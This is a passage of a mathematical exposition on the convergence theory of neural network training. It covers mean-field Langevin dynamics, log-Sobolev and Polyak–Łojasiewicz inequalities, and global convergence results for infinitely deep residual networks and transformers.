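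Adding Gaussian noise to every unit's motion removes the need for this hypothesis. The resulting process is the mean-field Langevin dynamics. The noise spreads the units out, which has the same effect as adding an entropy term to the objective. If q is the density of the units and ν the strength of the noise, training minimises

L(q) = F(q) + ν E_q[log q],

as *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) sets out. F contains the loss and usually a penalty on large weights. The added term is small when the density is spread out.

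At any moment, let p_q be the density proportional to exp(−F′(q)/ν), where F′(q) is the potential in which the units currently move. The units would settle into p_q if this potential stopped changing. The main assumption is a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with a constant ρ > 0 that is the same for all q:

KL(q|p_q) ≤ (1/2ρ) · E_q|∇ log(q/p_q)|².

Here KL is the relative entropy, which is zero only when q = p_q. The objective falls at the rate ν² E_q|∇ log(q/p_q)|², so by the inequality it falls at least as fast as 2ρν² · KL(q|p_q). Convexity of F gives L(q) − L* ≤ ν · KL(q|p_q), where L* is the minimum. Together,

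dL/ds ≤ −2ρν (L − L*).

The gap to the minimum therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2ρνs). *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves exponential convergence under this kind of assumption. These results do not assume that the flow converges or that training starts near a solution.

One drawback is that L differs from the original objective. For example, in the potential ½|u|², noise of strength ν keeps each weight's variance at ν, whereas without noise the weight would settle at zero. The minimiser of L therefore generally has a higher value of F than the best network without noise.

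The other price is speed. Suppose the potential consists of a penalty ½κ|u|² and a remaining part of size at most B, as can happen when the output weights are fixed. A standard perturbation result then gives

ρ ≥ (κ/ν) · e^(−4B/ν),

so the guaranteed rate 2ρν is 2κ · e^(−4B/ν). For κ = B = 1, this is about 0.04 at ν = 1 but only about 10^(−17) at ν = 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, but the exponential dependence can be real. When a barrier separates two valleys of a fixed potential, the time that weak noise takes to carry a unit across grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by ν.

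*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* proves that the original, unregularised loss converges to its minimum if the noise ν decreases like C/log s, with C large enough. This schedule is extremely slow. With C = 1, the noise reaches 0.1 at s ≈ 22,000, 0.05 at s ≈ 485 million and 0.01 at s ≈ 10^43.

### Very deep residual networks

For deep networks, there is a way to prove convergence without noise and without assuming a limit, but only from a favourable start. In a residual network with D layers, layer k adds a small correction to its input:

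xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/D) Fₖ(xₖ).

This is an Euler step for a differential equation. As D goes to infinity, the layers form a continuum, and the network becomes a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE),

dx/dt = F_t(x), for t from 0 to 1.

Depth takes the place of physical time, and x(1) is the output. In the mean-field version, F_t is an average over a separate distribution of units at each depth.

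If the loss for one example is ½|x(1) − y|², its adjoint solves

−dp/dt = A(t)ᵀp, with p(1) = x(1) − y,

where A(t) is the matrix of derivatives of F_t with respect to x. In the neural PDE, the residual drives the adjoint at all physical times. Here the error enters only at the last layer, and the adjoint carries it back through the network.

Writing |A| for the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, the adjoint equation gives d|p|/dt ≤ |A| · |p|. Dividing by |p| and integrating from t to 1 yields log|p(1)| − log|p(t)| ≤ ∫|A|, or

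|p(t)| ≥ e^(−∫|A|) · |p(1)|, with the integral running from t to 1.

So if the output is wrong, an error signal of at least this size reaches every layer. The skip connections make this possible by passing each layer's input on unchanged. With 100 layers and |A| = 2, each layer multiplies the signal's size by at least 0.98, so at least 0.98^100 ≈ 13% of it reaches the first layer, close to the continuous bound e^(−2).

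### From the adjoint to a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Suppose there are n examples with errors rⱼ = xⱼ(1) − yⱼ, and the loss is their average, J = (1/2n) Σⱼ |rⱼ|². Let K_t be the tangent kernel of the layer at depth t, with the adjoints pⱼ(t) in place of the errors, and let Λ be the integral over depth of its smallest eigenvalue. If ∫|A| is at most a for every example, then

|∇J|² = (1/n²) ∫ p(t)·K_t p(t) dt ≥ (Λ/n²) · e^(−2a) · Σⱼ |rⱼ|² = (2Λe^(−2a)/n) · J.

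This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, but it holds only locally because a and Λ change as the units move. The neural PDE proof uses upper bounds on the adjoint to limit how fast the dissipation changes, while this proof needs a lower bound to keep the gradient from vanishing.

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024) used this approach in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* to prove convergence to a global minimiser. Their theorem mainly requires that, at the start of training, each layer has enough units with different features, though finitely many are enough, and that the loss is small enough. They measure distance by applying W₂ separately at each depth, so that units move within their own layer, as in ordinary training.

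Several earlier results for the same kind of model were conditional, like Chizat and Bach's theorem. Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues proved that the limit is optimal if the parameters converge, according to Barboni and colleagues. Isobe proved convergence, but for analytic units and a loss with an added regularisation term.

### How small the starting loss has to be

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, give an explicit condition for stacks of attention layers:

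J(0) < C · Λ₀³/n³,

where Λ₀ is Λ at the start, for the part of the kernel that comes from the value matrices. The constant C depends on the size of the starting weights.

The powers follow from a first-exit argument. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes Λ by at most a constant times n·d, so Λ stays above Λ₀/2 within a radius of order Λ₀/n. Inside this ball, the inequality holds with a constant of order Λ₀/n, so the path length is at most of order √(nJ(0)/Λ₀). The path stays in the ball if its length is smaller than the radius, which gives the condition. Ten times as many examples therefore require a starting loss a thousand times smaller, even if Λ₀ stays the same. When the condition holds, the loss decays exponentially at a rate of order Λ₀/n.

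A one-dimensional model shows why a condition on the starting loss can be necessary. If dx/dt = θ(t)x with x(0) = 1, the output is exp(∫θ dt), which is always positive. All weights θ(t) start at zero, so the output starts at 1, and the starting loss is below ½ exactly when the target y lies between 0 and 2. Training then fits the target. If y = −1, the starting loss is 2. Training drives the weights towards −∞, the output decays like 1/s in training time s, and the loss tends to ½. The integral of |A| grows without limit, so the lower bound on the adjoint at the first layer goes to zero.

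The mean-field model lets units move far, but the theorem's proof covers only runs in which they stay within a small radius, of order Λ₀/n, of their starting positions. Barboni and colleagues treat a small starting loss as equivalent to the rescaling in earlier lazy-regime theorems for attention. Petit and colleagues need no such condition for their single attention layer, but they have to assume convergence.

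The kernel condition is easier to check. If all value matrices start at zero, each layer initially leaves its input unchanged, so the starting kernel is the same at every depth and depends only on the input tokens and the distribution of the score parameters. Barboni and colleagues prove that if finitely many tokens are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this kernel is almost surely injective, meaning that it maps only the zero adjoint to zero.

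They also prove injectivity for some continuous token distributions, but there it does not provide a spectral gap. Two tokens very close together produce almost the same response, so adjoint values of opposite sign at the two tokens nearly cancel. Such pairs exist at arbitrarily small distances, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the convergence condition cannot hold. The exponential rate therefore applies only to finite sets of tokens.

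Depth also affects results in the lazy regime. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) studies a network of width N that uses the same weights at every depth, with the scale factor N^(−1/2). It bounds the change in the output's gradient, per unit of parameter movement, by a constant times T·e^(CT)/√N, where T is the length of the depth interval. With C = 1, going from T = 5 to T = 10 multiplies the width needed for the same bound by about 88,000.

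*Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs* (2025) combines depth with the entropy term from Langevin training. For typical data distributions, it proves a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality around the minimiser of the regularised objective. This gives exponential convergence from starting points close enough to that minimiser, but not from an arbitrary start.
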